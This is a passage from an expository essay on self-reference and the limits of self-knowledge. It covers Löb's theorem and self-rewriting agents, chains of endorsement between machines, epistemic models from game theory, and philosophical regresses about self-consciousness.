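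Bolander keeps the principles but applies them only to certain sentences. He draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences its truth directly depends on, so a self-referential sentence lies on a loop. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had already proved in 1988 that the principles in Montague's theorem are consistent if they cover only sentences that attribute knowledge of particular facts, such as "I know that the black block is on the floor". Thomason's principles are also consistent under this restriction. Bolander extended this result to "protected" sentences, which can generalise about knowledge as long as each generalisation covers only sentences of the simpler kind.

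The robot can therefore reason about the sentence "I know no basic fact about the striped block", where a basic fact is something like "the striped block is on the floor" or its negation. The sentence must be limited to basic facts because the robot does know, by logic alone, that the striped block is either on the floor or not.

For protected sentences, all the principles are consistent together, including perfect introspection and knowledge of factivity. The robot still can't apply them to "I never believe both a sentence and its negation", because that sentence covers all its beliefs, but it can apply them to a version about simpler sentences. As in 3-Lisp's reflective tower, the robot can examine everything at the level below but not everything at its own. Bolander proved only that his restriction is enough to prevent contradictions, so some of the sentences it excludes may be harmless.

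### Trusting one's own proofs

For a formal theory, proving "if φ is provable, then φ" is the counterpart of a machine's knowing that it is factive. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory meeting the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem can prove this conditional only when it already proves φ.

To see why, suppose a theory *T* proves "if φ is provable in *T*, then φ". Adding the negation of φ to *T* as an axiom gives a new theory, which proves that *T* does not prove φ. But *T* fails to prove φ exactly when the new theory is consistent, so the new theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent, which means that *T* proves φ.

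In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) applied this to an agent that acts on proofs. The agent has a default action and takes a different one only if it has a proof in *T* that the alternative is at least as good. One alternative might be to replace itself with a successor of the same design. The obvious argument for doing so is that the successor will depart from its own default only if it has proved that this is no worse, and whatever it proves is true.

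The agent has to prove that last clause in *T*. If the successor also uses *T*, then by Löb's theorem *T* can prove the clause only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible choice. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, a name they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. An agent that relies on standard set theory can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

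Adding the missing trust as an axiom would make *T* inconsistent. It would also lead to bad decisions, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later successor will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every successor reasons the same way, relying on the next like the borrowers in the sugar example, and none of them ever presses the button. An agent without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button immediately.

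An agent can get round the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be standard set theory, let *T*₁ add axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that starts with *T*₇ can give its successor *T*₆, and that successor can give its own successor *T*₅. This is like going backwards through one of Turing's series of theories. After seven rewrites the agent is down to *T*₀ and can't justify another rewrite in the same way.

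### Why chains of endorsement end

A more powerful starting theory would allow more rewrites, but Alexander (2019) proved in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* that a chain of total endorsements can't continue forever. One machine totally endorses another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is factive. In these terms, Reinhardt's theorem is that no machine can totally endorse itself.

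The proof ranks machines by the ordinals they know about. It uses programs as notations for ordinals. A program that outputs nothing stands for 0, and a program that outputs only that program stands for 1. In general, a program is a notation if all its outputs are notations, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs stand for. A program that outputs a notation for every whole number therefore stands for ω. A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to be notations.

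Suppose machine *A* totally endorses machine *B*, and both know the general rule that a program is a notation if all its outputs are.

1. *A* knows *B*'s code, so it knows of a program *n* that lists exactly the programs that *B* knows to be notations.
2. *A* knows that *B* is factive, so it knows that every program on this list really is a notation.
3. By the general rule, *A* knows that *n* itself is a notation.
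4. The ordinal for *n* is the smallest one greater than all those *B* knows about, which is *B*'s rank. *A* therefore has a higher rank than *B*.

For example, if *B* knows notations for all the whole numbers and nothing larger, its rank is ω. *A* then knows a notation for ω, so its rank is at least ω + 1.

Ranks therefore fall at each step down a chain of endorsement, and a descending sequence of ordinals always ends. Even from ω, the first step down is to a whole number, and if that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. Machines can't endorse one another in a circle either, since each would have to outrank itself. Alexander points out that this argument does not depend on a diagonal construction like Gödel's.

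In his 2014 paper, Alexander reports that a chain of machines can be infinite even when they all know their own and one another's exact codes, provided that each knows only the machines below it to be factive. The machines must be ordered so that there is no endless descent.

Alexander calls a machine's rank its intelligence, and argues that his theorem casts doubt on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly design more intelligent successors. A designer would presumably know its successor's code and make sure it believed no mathematical falsehoods, so it would totally endorse the successor and outrank it. But a designer can build a system without being able to prove that everything the system concludes is true. The rank also measures only knowledge of ordinals, and a machine with a lower rank might be much better at everything else. Alexander allows that two designers could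 create a successor with a higher rank than either, if each kept part of the code secret from the other.

Trust can also continue forever if it covers fewer statements. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless sequence of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory trusts the next about statements of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". The statement "at every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world" has this form if a computer can check it for any given *t*. An agent can use this sequence to justify any number of rewrites. Alexander's theorem doesn't rule this out, because his proof needs one machine to trust another about which programs are notations for ordinals, and no statement of this simple form can express that.

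## Whether agents know the structure of their own information

Each machine in Reinhardt's theorem has a code that determines which sentences it knows. Economists and game theorists usually model an agent's knowledge by the situations it cannot tell apart, without using sentences or codes. Robert Aumann brought this approach into economics in 1976. The access regress then becomes a question of whether the agent knows which situations it cannot tell apart.

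Suppose somebody tosses two coins and Ann sees only the first. The four possible states are HH, HT, TH and TT, with the first coin written first. Ann can't tell HH from HT, or TH from TT, so her information partition has two cells, {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. An event is any set of states. In a given state, Ann knows an event if it contains every state in her current cell, and K(*E*) is the set of states in which she knows *E*.

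Let *E* be "at least one coin shows heads", which is {HH, HT, TH}. In HH and HT, Ann's cell lies entirely inside *E*, so she knows *E*. In TH and TT, her cell includes TT, which is outside *E*, so she doesn't. The event that she knows *E*, K(*E*), is therefore {HH, HT}. In those two states, her cell also lies inside K(*E*), so she knows that she knows *E*. In TH and TT, her cell contains only states where she doesn't know *E*, so she knows that she doesn't know it.

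Ann's partition is a way of dividing up the states, not a set of them, so it isn't an event. The model therefore has no direct way to express whether she knows it. Heifetz, in *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999), quotes Aumann's worry, from notes of 1989, that representing what people know about the partitions seems to require another model on top of the first. That model has partitions too, so it needs a third, and so on, "without end even in the transfinite domain".

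The problem is easier to see with a second person, Bob, who sees only the second coin. His cells are {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}. In all four states he knows how the second coin fell, so Ann automatically knows that he does. If she is unsure whether Bob looked, the modeller needs two states for each result of the tosses, one where he looked and one where he didn't, which makes eight in all. Ann then no longer knows whether Bob knows how the second coin fell. But in all eight states she is unsure whether he looked, so Bob automatically knows that she is unsure. To make him doubt this, the modeller needs still more states.

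### One agent with perfect introspection

For Ann alone, the series adds nothing after the first step. She has the same knowledge throughout a cell, so K(*E*) and the event that she doesn't know *E* always consist of whole cells. Applying K to a set of whole cells leaves it unchanged, so both events are fixed points of K. A second model describing her knowledge of her own knowledge would therefore contain no new events.

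Fukuda (2024), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model Itself?*, makes this precise by treating an agent's information as a function that assigns to each state a list of the events the agent believes there. An agent is certain of the function if, in every state, it believes everything that is true of its list in that state. In HH, Ann knows four events: {HH, HT}, {HH, HT, TH}, {HH, HT, TT}, and the set of all four states. She has the same list in HT and a different one in TH and TT, so she always knows which list is hers.

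Fukuda proves that an agent with only true beliefs, who also believes whatever follows from them, is certain of its own list exactly when it has perfect introspection. So the series collapses because of the introspection axioms, which any model with a partition satisfies automatically. The access regress starts from the question of how an agent reads its own information. The axioms assume that the agent has already read all of it, without using any time or memory. This assumption is at least consistent. Reinhardt's theorem doesn't apply to Ann, because she has no code to know. But consistency gives no reason to think that a real agent has this kind of access.

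An agent can fail to know the structure of its own information. Suppose Ann can't see two coins but has a detector that beeps when the first coin shows heads, and she draws no conclusion from silence. In HH and HT, she hears the beep and considers only those two states possible. In TH and TT, she hears nothing and considers all four states possible. When she hears nothing, she doesn't know that the first coin shows heads, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it, because for all she can tell she is in HH, where she would know.

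If Ann understood how her information worked, she would infer tails from the silence, but if she doesn't understand it, where her beliefs come from is hard to explain. Fukuda answers that such an agent is certain of only half of the function. Whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it, but she can fail to notice that she doesn't know something.

### What changes with two agents

Ann might know Bob's partition by knowing the rule that he sees the second coin, or by knowing which of his cells he is in, and so what he saw. Fukuda's notion of certainty, applied to another person, requires the second kind of knowledge, which is far too strong. Suppose everyone's knowledge is true and everyone is certain of everyone else's list. If Bob knows *E*, then Ann knows that Bob knows *E*. Bob can know *E* only where *E* is true, so Ann can infer *E*. She therefore knows everything Bob knows,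 and by the same argument he knows everything she knows.

If beliefs can be false, two agents may still disagree. In Fukuda's three-state example, both agents can recognise state 1. In states 2 and 3, one agent is always sure that it is state 2, the other can't tell which of the two it is, and each is certain of what the other believes.

So game theorists need only the weaker claim, that Ann knows the rule. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, argues that this takes no extra assumption. His argument relies on two properties of K. If two events contain the same states, an agent who knows one also knows the other, and an agent knows any event that contains every state it considers possible. "Ann knows that Bob knows *E*" therefore means only that the set of states in which Bob knows *E* contains Ann's cell, and she needs no separate knowledge of how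 Bob gets his information.

This is right about K, but the problem remains for people. Suppose Ann peeks at the second coin and sees heads. In the four-state model, "the second coin shows heads" and "Bob knows that the second coin shows heads" are the same event, {HH, TH}, so by peeking she also learns that Bob knows this. A real person in her place might still wonder whether Bob was paying attention. Moscati accepts that K differs from ordinary knowledge and thinks the puzzle comes from confusing the two. But a modeller who chooses four states instead of eight still assumes that Ann has no such doubts.

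### Putting the model inside itself

An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact that the event is common knowledge is then also common knowledge, because it adds nothing to this endless list. Gilboa (1988), in *Information and Meta Information*, used this property to build a model that can include the statement "this model is common knowledge". A simpler version is enough to state and prove that the agents' information sets are common knowledge.

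The series of models then stops because common knowledge is a fixed point. But, as Fukuda points out, Gilboa's result is about one specially constructed model, whereas Fukuda's test of certainty applies to any model. Gilboa's construction lets someone assume common knowledge in one statement, without an infinite stack of models, but it doesn't show that actual agents have common knowledge of anything.

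Aumann tried to make the assumption unnecessary by building the states out of sentences. The language starts with basic sentences such as "it is raining" and forms new ones with "not", "and", "Ann knows that" and "Bob knows that". A state is a consistent list of these sentences that is also complete, meaning that for each sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation. To be consistent, the list must also obey the axioms that knowledge is true, that agents know the consequences of what they know, and that they have perfect introspection.

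The partitions now follow from the states. Two lists are in the same cell for Ann if they contain the same sentences beginning with "Ann knows that". The states already include the doubts about Bob, because some lists contain "Bob knows that it is raining" and others contain its negation. Aumann argued that Ann needs to know only what "Bob knows that" means, because otherwise she couldn't consider the sentences. He concluded that everyone knows the partitions. *Interactive epistemology I* (Aumann 1999) presents this sentence-based approach as the answer to whether agents can take the states and partitions as given.

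### Different partitions that fit the same sentences

Heifetz accepts the point about what the words mean but not the conclusion about the partitions. Aumann's partitions are the coarsest ones that make every sentence on every list true. Heifetz proves that many finer partitions also make all these sentences true.

His construction has one basic fact, such as whether it is raining, and gives each player an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Players know their own sequences. If a player's first digit is 1, that player knows whether it is raining. If digit *n* + 1 is 1, the player knows the other player's digit *n*. A 0 means the player lacks that knowledge. So if Ann's second digit is 1, she knows whether Bob knows whether it is raining, and if Bob's third digit is 1, he knows whether she knows this. The truth of a sentence in which "knows" is nested *n* deep depends only on the weather and the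 first *n* digits of each sequence.

Suppose all of Ann's digits are 0, so she knows none of Bob's. Someone then tells her whether Bob's digits eventually stop changing. This splits her cell in two, but it doesn't change which sentences she knows.

1. Take any sentence that Ann didn't know before. It was false in at least one state that she considered possible.
2. The truth of that sentence depends on only a finite number of Bob's digits.
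3. With those digits fixed, the rest of his sequence can either settle down or keep changing forever.
4. Each half of the divided cell therefore contains a state in which the sentence is false, so Ann still doesn't know it.

With one basic fact and two players, Heifetz finds that as many pairs of partitions fit the sentences as there are sets of real numbers between 0 and 1, which is the largest number possible. So it is a real assumption that Aumann's partitions are common knowledge, and the sentences can't express it.

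### Why no knowledge space is universal

One remedy is to allow infinitely long sentences, so that a list can include whether Bob's digits settle down. But Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, proved that there is no upper limit on how long the sentences would have to be.

A knowledge space is a set of states, with a partition of the states for each player and a record of the basic facts that hold in each state. Level 0 contains the events that these facts define. Level 1 adds events about what the players know of level 0, level 2 adds events about what they know of level 1, and so on. Level ω comes after all the finite levels and adds knowledge about events from any of them. The rank of the space is the first level after which no new events appear.

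The four-state model of the coins has rank 0, because the results of the tosses already distinguish every state. In the eight-state model, level 0 doesn't distinguish a state in which Bob looked from the matching one in which he didn't. Level 1 does, because Bob knows how the second coin fell only if he looked, so the rank is 1. Each new level has to separate some states that earlier levels left together. A space with *n* states therefore has a rank of at most *n* − 1, so Aumann's series always ends if the model is finite.

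To get higher ranks, Heifetz and Samet use an example with two drinkers and a coin. Each player is either sober or drunk at each of stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and always knows their own record. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin fell. A player who is sober at any later finite stage knows whether the other was sober at the stage before. Each player reaches a finite stage from which they stay drunk through all the remaining finite stages.

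Suppose Ann is sober at stages 0 and 2 and drunk at all the other finite stages. She knows how the coin fell and whether Bob was sober at stage 1. She knows nothing about Bob from stage 2 onwards, so his final run might have begun at stage 10 or at stage 11. In general, a player can't tell from what they know at the finite stages whether the other's final run began at an even or an odd stage. So the construction can add a stage ω, at which a sober player learns which it was. At stage ω + 1, a sober player learns whether the other was sober at stage ω, and the construction continues through the ordinals, as Turing's series of theories did. For every ordinal there is a space with that rank. Such a space doesn't have to be especially large, since countably many states are enough for rank ω + 1.

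A universal knowledge space would be one into which every other space could be mapped without changing the basic facts or what anyone knows. A modeller who used it could be sure of not leaving out a relevant possibility. But Heifetz and Samet show that such a map never leads to a space of lower rank. For any candidate universal space, they can construct another of higher rank, which therefore can't be mapped into the candidate. So no universal knowledge space exists if there are at least two players and two possible states of nature.

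Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that a universal type space does exist for probabilistic beliefs. Probabilistic beliefs differ from knowledge here because the probabilities of simple events determine the probabilities of their limits. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob's final run began at stage 0 with probability ½, at stage 1 with probability ¼, at stage 2 with probability ⅛, and so on. The probability that it began at an even stage must then be ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔, so there is nothing left to specify at stage ω. With knowledge, the finite stages can leave such questions open. If we are told only that there is no finite stage at which Ann knows whether Bob was sober, she might still know whether his final run began at an even or an odd stage, or she might not.

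In *Hierarchies of knowledge*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) construct a standard space for each ordinal, whose states describe the players' knowledge at every level below that ordinal. Any knowledge space fits inside one of these standard spaces, as long as no two of its states match at every level, and the levels below that ordinal then determine all the higher ones. A modeller can therefore describe any given situation completely by including enough levels, but no single number of levels is enough for every situation.

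### Counting only finite sentences

In *Of what one cannot speak, must one pass over in silence?*, Roy and Pacuit argue that this result depends on counting differences that the agents could never express. Heifetz and Samet require a map to preserve knowledge of every event, including events that no finite sentence describes, while Roy and Pacuit require it only to preserve the truth of every sentence in a finite language. Under this weaker requirement, they say, Aumann's collection of complete lists is universal, because any state of any model can be mapped to the list of sentences true there. The states in the drinkers' story can all be mapped this way, whatever their rank.

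Their proof needs a small repair because their language also has a symbol for common knowledge. Consider a list that contains "everyone knows *p*", "everyone knows that everyone knows *p*" and so on forever, together with "*p* is not common knowledge". These sentences can't all be true in one state, but no proof can derive a contradiction from them, since a proof uses only finitely many of them. The standard construction allows such lists as states, so some sentences on its lists are false in the model.

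The conclusion still holds. For each complete list that is true in some state of some model, we can choose one such model, then combine all the chosen models as separate parts of a single model. That model is universal in Roy and Pacuit's sense.

Whether a modeller should ignore the finer differences remains open, though doing so seems reasonable in most applications. If Ann could bet on whether Bob's final run began at an even stage, the bet's outcome would matter to the players. The modeller should then include that outcome among the basic facts, and a short sentence would express it. But this works one case at a time and doesn't give a single space that includes every such fact in advance.

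A richer language can also cause a contradiction. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, describe a case in which Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, the assumption is true, and with perfect introspection she can see this, so she shouldn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, the assumption is false, and she can see that too, so she should believe it is wrong. These beliefs are therefore impossible, much as Russell's barber is.

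Brandenburger and Keisler prove that every belief model of a certain kind has a "hole". If the players can use all of the analyst's tools, there are statements that they can think about but can't assume. The hole comes from a diagonal contradiction, so unlike the drinkers' series, it wouldn't go away if the model had more levels.

### Knowing whether one knows everything

Rathke (April 2026) concludes in *Knowing that you do not know everything* that a rational agent can't know whether it knows everything. This seems to put a further limit on what agents know about their own information. He assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent who knows an event also knows any event that contains it. Unlike most models, his doesn't assume that agents always know Ω, the set of all states.

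The event ¬K(Ω) occurs when the agent doesn't know Ω. The main theorem is that the agent never knows that this event has occurred.

1. Knowledge is true, so if the agent knew ¬K(Ω), it would be in a state where it didn't know Ω.
2. Ω contains ¬K(Ω), so an agent who knew ¬K(Ω) would also know Ω.
3. No state meets both conditions, so the agent never knows ¬K(Ω).

The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on Rathke's interpretation of K(Ω) = Ω as "the agent knows everything". Ω is the least informative event, because it is true in every state. Ann knows Ω in all four states of the original model, but she doesn't know how the second coin fell, and she knows that she doesn't know. So she satisfies both of Rathke's assumptions and also knows that she doesn't know everything, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Similarly, Carlson's machine knew that some true sentence was missing from its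 list.

The theorem is vacuous unless there are states in which the agent doesn't know Ω. Since Ω contains every event, an agent in such a state can't know any event. So the theorem shows only that an agent who knows nothing doesn't know that it knows nothing. This is unsurprising, because an agent who knew that would know something.

Suppose an agent is either awake or asleep, knows that it is awake when it is, and knows nothing when it is asleep. K(Ω) is then the event that the agent is awake. As the theorem requires, the agent never knows that it is asleep. But when it is awake, it knows that K(Ω) has occurred, so it isn't always ignorant about K(Ω). Rathke also considers an agent that learns something new. This agent can know that it lacked knowledge earlier, as someone who wakes up can know that they were asleep, but the theorem still applies to its present knowledge.

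Rathke claims more broadly that the agent can't know whether K(Ω) equals Ω. Whether they are equal depends on what the agent would know in every state, which makes it a feature of the whole model, like Ann's partition, rather than an event within it. The theorem is about an event, so it can't settle whether the agent knows this feature. To represent doubt about it, a modeller has to add states in which the agent's information works differently, which is the step that started Aumann's series.

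## The same regress in theories of self-consciousness

Aumann's models assume that an agent has already read all of its own information. Philosophers of mind have tried to explain how a mind could do this, and many of their explanations rely on a second, smaller mind inside the first.

John Locke compared the mind to a dark room where light from a small opening casts a picture of the outside world on the wall. A picture of an apple can help someone get the apple only if something in the room looks at it and understands it, and that viewer would need a viewer of its own. Philosophers call the viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson compares this idea to the theory that a clock can work only if it has a smaller clock inside. He adds that if a homunculus did the thinking, it would be hard to see why people need such complicated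 brains.

Consciousness raises a similar problem. Suppose that a pain is conscious only if the person is aware of it, that this awareness is a second mental state, and that the second state has to be conscious too. Then the second state needs a third, the third needs a fourth, and so on, so a finite mind never has a conscious pain. The regress depends on all three assumptions, and most replies reject one of them.

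Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) uses the regress against the view that mental processes are conscious by definition. On that view, someone who makes an inference is conscious of inferring, conscious of being conscious of it, and so on, so every thought has infinitely many "onion-skins". An unconscious outermost skin would end the regress but contradict the definition, because it would be a mental process that isn't conscious. Ryle thought that people can usually report what they have just been doing without constantly monitoring it. Someone who constantly recalled hearing a knock at the door would soon be recalling that they had recalled it, with no attention left for anything else.

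### Fichte and Henrich

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte had raised the problem in the 1790s. *Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed* (Sá Pereira, 2021) quotes his argument. Fichte argued that if we become conscious of our consciousness only by making it an object, we need a further act to make that act an object, and so on, so that we always presuppose a subject and never find it.

Dieter Henrich revived the argument in a 1966 essay against the reflection theory, which holds that a subject becomes self-conscious by turning its attention back on itself. Dews (2025), in *Commemorating Dieter Henrich*, describes two faults that Henrich found in the theory. First, the subject must exist before it can turn its attention anywhere, so this act can't make it a subject. Second, it must recognise what it finds as itself. A customer who glances at a shop's security monitor may recognise herself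 by her hair or clothes, but only if she already knows that they are hers. If all her self-knowledge came from such recognition, each case would depend on an earlier one. If she knew who she was from the start, the theory would assume what it was meant to explain.

Alexander closed a similar gap by giving his machine an axiom about its own code. Henrich wanted to know how a mind could close the gap for itself.

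In Henrich's account, Fichte tried three formulas. The first was that the I "posits itself", coming into being and relating to itself in a single act. But such an act need not include any knowledge of itself, and the philosopher Ulrich Pothast asked how anyone could perform it before existing. Fichte then wrote that the I posits itself *as* positing itself. This adds the knowledge but doesn't explain how it relates to the act. His third formula, an activity with an eye set into it, is only a metaphor. *From Being Reflexive to Absolute Reflection* (Schick, 2021) defends Fichte's early conception against Henrich by reading it as a modified reflection theory.

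In 1970 Henrich distinguished consciousness, which he treated as an impersonal medium, from a self that organises what appears in it. He soon had to add a third component to connect the self with itself. Later in the 1970s he concluded that every explanation of this kind is circular, and that philosophers have to accept self-consciousness as basic.

Much of the circle disappears if a self-description doesn't have to identify anyone. A robot with a gauge wired to its own battery can measure its charge without first identifying the battery as its own. Ernst Tugendhat made a similar point about language in 1979. "I" refers to whoever says it, so a speaker can say "I am in pain" without first picking herself out. Henrich replied that the speaker must know that others could say the same of her, must know that they would credit her with this knowledge, and so on. His reply seems to confuse what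 the speaker could work out with what she must already have worked out.

Sá Pereira argues that Tugendhat's solution brings the puzzle back, and relies instead on the fact that each person is identical with their own body. The gauge works for much the same reason. But neither a person's identity with their body nor the gauge's wiring explains why there is any experience, so Henrich may still be right that something basic remains unexplained.

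### The act that is always left out

Ryle also used a regress to explain why the self seems elusive. He imagined a singing-master who mocks a pupil by parodying each word the pupil sings. If the master tries to do the same to his own singing, parodies included, he never gets past the first word, because his latest parody always remains to be parodied. In the same way, a comment on one's own conduct leaves out the act of making that comment. A later comment can cover that act, but leaves itself out. Ryle called this "eternal penultimacy". He thought it explained why my self of yesterday seems fully describable, while my self of today eludes me, though not other people.

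Ryle was right about parody, since a word can't be an exaggerated imitation of itself. But a sentence can correctly describe itself, as "This sentence has five words" does, and a diarist can truthfully write "this is today's only entry". Ryle also claimed that a prediction of one's own acts must overlook at least one relevant fact, the act of predicting. But the forecast that Peter would work for 8 hours allowed for its own effect on him. Ryle's argument applies to acts that each deal with one earlier act, like Tristram Shandy's diary entries.

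In Edge's *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, Markus Gabriel points out that thinking about his overall mental state changes that state, and that a further thought about the thinking doesn't help. The change doesn't make every such thought false. The thought "I am thinking about my own mind" becomes true because of it. Panic is a harder case, because examining it calmly would end it. Ryle, who took the example from David Hume, concluded that people have to study panic by looking back on it.

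### Ways to stop the series

*Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) starts from the commonsense idea that we are aware of ourselves as being in our conscious states. Higher-order theorists accept that this awareness is usually a separate state, but deny that it must be conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they hold that a state is conscious because the person perceives it or has a thought about it. On this view, if someone sees a red apple and has the unconscious thought that they are seeing red, the seeing is conscious. The thought would become conscious only if they had a third state about it, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as rare on most such theories.

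The series now ends after two steps, but consciousness then has to come from a relation to a state that isn't itself conscious. It isn't obvious why a thought about a pain makes the pain conscious when a thought about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious. The thought might also be about a pain that the person doesn't have. *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of* (Brown, 2019) describes theories on which the higher-order state alone determines what the experience is like, which makes the pain itself seem unnecessary.

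Other theorists put both contents into one state, so that the seeing also represents itself. This gives up the separation between a state and the awareness of it. The containment problem returns if the state must represent everything about itself. The theory is coherent if the state can leave things out, just as "this sentence has five words" doesn't describe its own grammar.

Realpe-Gómez proposes to avoid the regress with two subsystems that observe each other, which replaces the endless series with a loop. But if each subsystem can observe only because the other does, the loop doesn't explain how either can observe, just as saying that Anne borrowed her sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Anne, doesn't explain where the sugar came from.

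Jean-Paul Sartre held that a person is aware of what they are doing before they reflect on it, and that this awareness is not a second act. Roessler's *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* adapts one of Sartre's examples. A man is absorbed in counting his cigarettes and isn't thinking about himself. When somebody asks what he is doing, he can answer at once, without observing himself.

Matthew Boyle has recently applied this idea to belief. On his account, to believe something is to have an answer to a question, and a person who gives that answer is implicitly aware of the belief. Reflection then makes explicit what the person already knew. If an expert were asked how she knows that she expects a third world war, and she cited her own statements as good evidence, Boyle says he would want to speak to the believer rather than to her biographer.

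Boyle adds that implicit awareness doesn't require the concept of belief. Roessler, who agrees with much of Boyle's view, sees a dilemma. Knowing *that* one believes something seems to require the concept, so implicit awareness without it isn't yet this knowledge. But then the awareness looks like evidence from which a person learns about the belief, which is the kind of inner access Boyle rejects. Roessler suggests treating implicit awareness as an ability to say what one is doing or thinking without having to find out. This is close to Ryle's view and stops the series in the same way, but it gives up the idea that awareness is present all along and not merely available.

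Marvin Minsky's explanation is that people stop because they get confused. In *Knowing Ourselves*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, a woman called Mary can't examine her entire self, so she describes her mental model of herself. She could go on to model that model, but people soon lose track of the levels, as they do with the nested clauses in "the rat that the cat that the dog worried killed". They may also end a series of questions about their motives with "I simply wanted to". This is a plausible account of where people stop, but it helps with the regress only if each model is useful before the next exists. Otherwise, stopping at the fourth level would leave the first three unfinished.

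### Szangolies's self-reading pattern

Jochen Szangolies combines the representation and its reader in one pattern of brain activity. He compares the homunculus to preformationism, an old doctrine that each organism grows from a miniature version of itself, which must contain miniatures of its own offspring. Von Neumann's automaton avoids this nesting by following a description of itself and then copying the description. Szangolies proposes that states of mind work the same way, each building the next.

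1. The sight of the apple adds a new part, *E*, to the pattern's stored description.
2. The pattern uses the changed description to build a successor that includes *E*, and gives it a copy of that description.
3. The successor reconstructs its complete description, as a quine does, and searches for a proof that a certain signal to the muscles will get the agent fed.
4. If it finds a proof, it produces the signal and the agent grabs the apple.

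No separate reader has to interpret *E*, but so far the pattern represents only itself. To explain how it could be about the world, Szangolies uses a theorem that eliminates self-reference from certain formulas. Let *p* be "the pattern sends the signal" and *q* be "the agent gets fed or nothing much changes". The pattern's rule is that *p* holds exactly when the pattern can prove "if *p*, then *q*". There is an equivalent rule that doesn't mention *p*:

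- If the pattern can prove *q*, it can also prove "if *p*, then *q*", so it sends the signal.
- If it sends the signal, it can prove "if *p*, then *q*". It can also prove that this is provable, so by its own rule it can prove *p*, and therefore *q*.

So the pattern acts exactly when it can prove *q*, a statement about the world. Szangolies treats this as the belief behind the action. The derivation works, but *q* is about food only because Szangolies specified that it is. Eliminating *p* doesn't explain how anything in a brain comes to stand for food.

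Löb's theorem matters because building a successor is also an action, so the pattern has to prove that the successor will serve the goal. If both use the same theory, the pattern faces the Löbian obstacle. Giving each successor a weaker theory allows only a limited number of changes of mind, unless the mind had ever-stronger predecessors. Szangolies recognises this as another form of the homunculus regress.

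Szangolies answers that the pattern only has to have the right belief, not prove that it has it, just as a red car doesn't have to prove that it is red. He thinks the pattern's intrinsic properties, meaning what it is like in itself and not how its parts are related, determine whether it has the belief. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher William Seager. The axioms of arithmetic don't settle Gödel's sentence *G*, but *G* is either true or false in any particular model of the axioms, meaning a collection of objects that satisfies them. Similarly, physics describes only relations, and intrinsic properties settle what the relations leave open. Szangolies identifies these properties with the qualities of subjective experience.

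He accepts that his view has serious drawbacks. It implies that no theory can fully describe such properties and no computation can produce them, so no scientific theory could completely explain consciousness. It also implies that an agent can't give any reason for trusting its next state of mind. He doesn't claim that minds can prove more than formal systems can.

The analogy with models doesn't seem to support the conclusion. The models in which *G* is false contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and some of these count as codes of proofs. A physical search never reaches them, so the pattern's structure determines whether the search finds a proof, and intrinsic properties make no difference. The regress of theories also depends on requiring each state of mind to prove the next one safe, but people change their minds without such a proof.

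The regress of readers has a simpler solution. A reader inside the mind leads to a regress only if it needs the same abilities it is supposed to explain. The engineer's 20-line reader passed on the file's contents without understanding them, and the processor ran it without a further reader.

### Whether access to one's own text shows anything about experience

Szangolies warns against inferring too much from quines. One of his programs reconstructs its own text, measures it, and produces a copy only if the text contains a question mark. It prints true statements about itself, but a program can print a true statement, such as "Socrates is mortal", without believing it.

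He uses a box with four switches and three lamps to show how little a mechanism determines what its states mean. Suppose the switches are up, down, down, up, and the lamps are off, on, on. If up and on mean 1, and each pair of switches is a binary number, the box has added 2 and 1 to get 3. If up and on mean 0, the same box has taken 1 and 2 and produced 4. If up and on mean 1 but the digits run from right to left, it has taken 1 and 2 and produced 6. A description of the box inside the box would be open to the same reinterpretation. The wiring and the robot's use of the reading connect its gauge with its battery, and a copy of its program adds nothing to that connection.

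Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can change any part of itself, including its proof searcher, after proving that the change is good. Schmidhuber calls the program "conscious" in the sense that it can inspect and modify its entire behaviour. He can define the word this way, but the definition doesn't show that the program has experiences. The 41-character quine also has complete access to its own text, and hardly anyone would call it conscious. People have experiences without a description of how their brains are wired. Quines do answer the objection that a machine can't represent itself without an endless series of copies, but that objection isn't about experience.

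### Hofstadter's comparison

Douglas Hofstadter compared the limits of self-knowledge with the theorems of Gödel, Turing, Alonzo Church and Alfred Tarski. He wrote that these theorems suggest that once a system's ability to represent its own structure reaches a critical point, the system is guaranteed never to represent itself totally. He called reaching that point "the kiss of death". If "structure" means a program's text, Kleene's recursion theorem shows that the claim is false. If it means everything the program will ever do, the theorems rule out a general method for working that out, but not correct predictions in particular cases.

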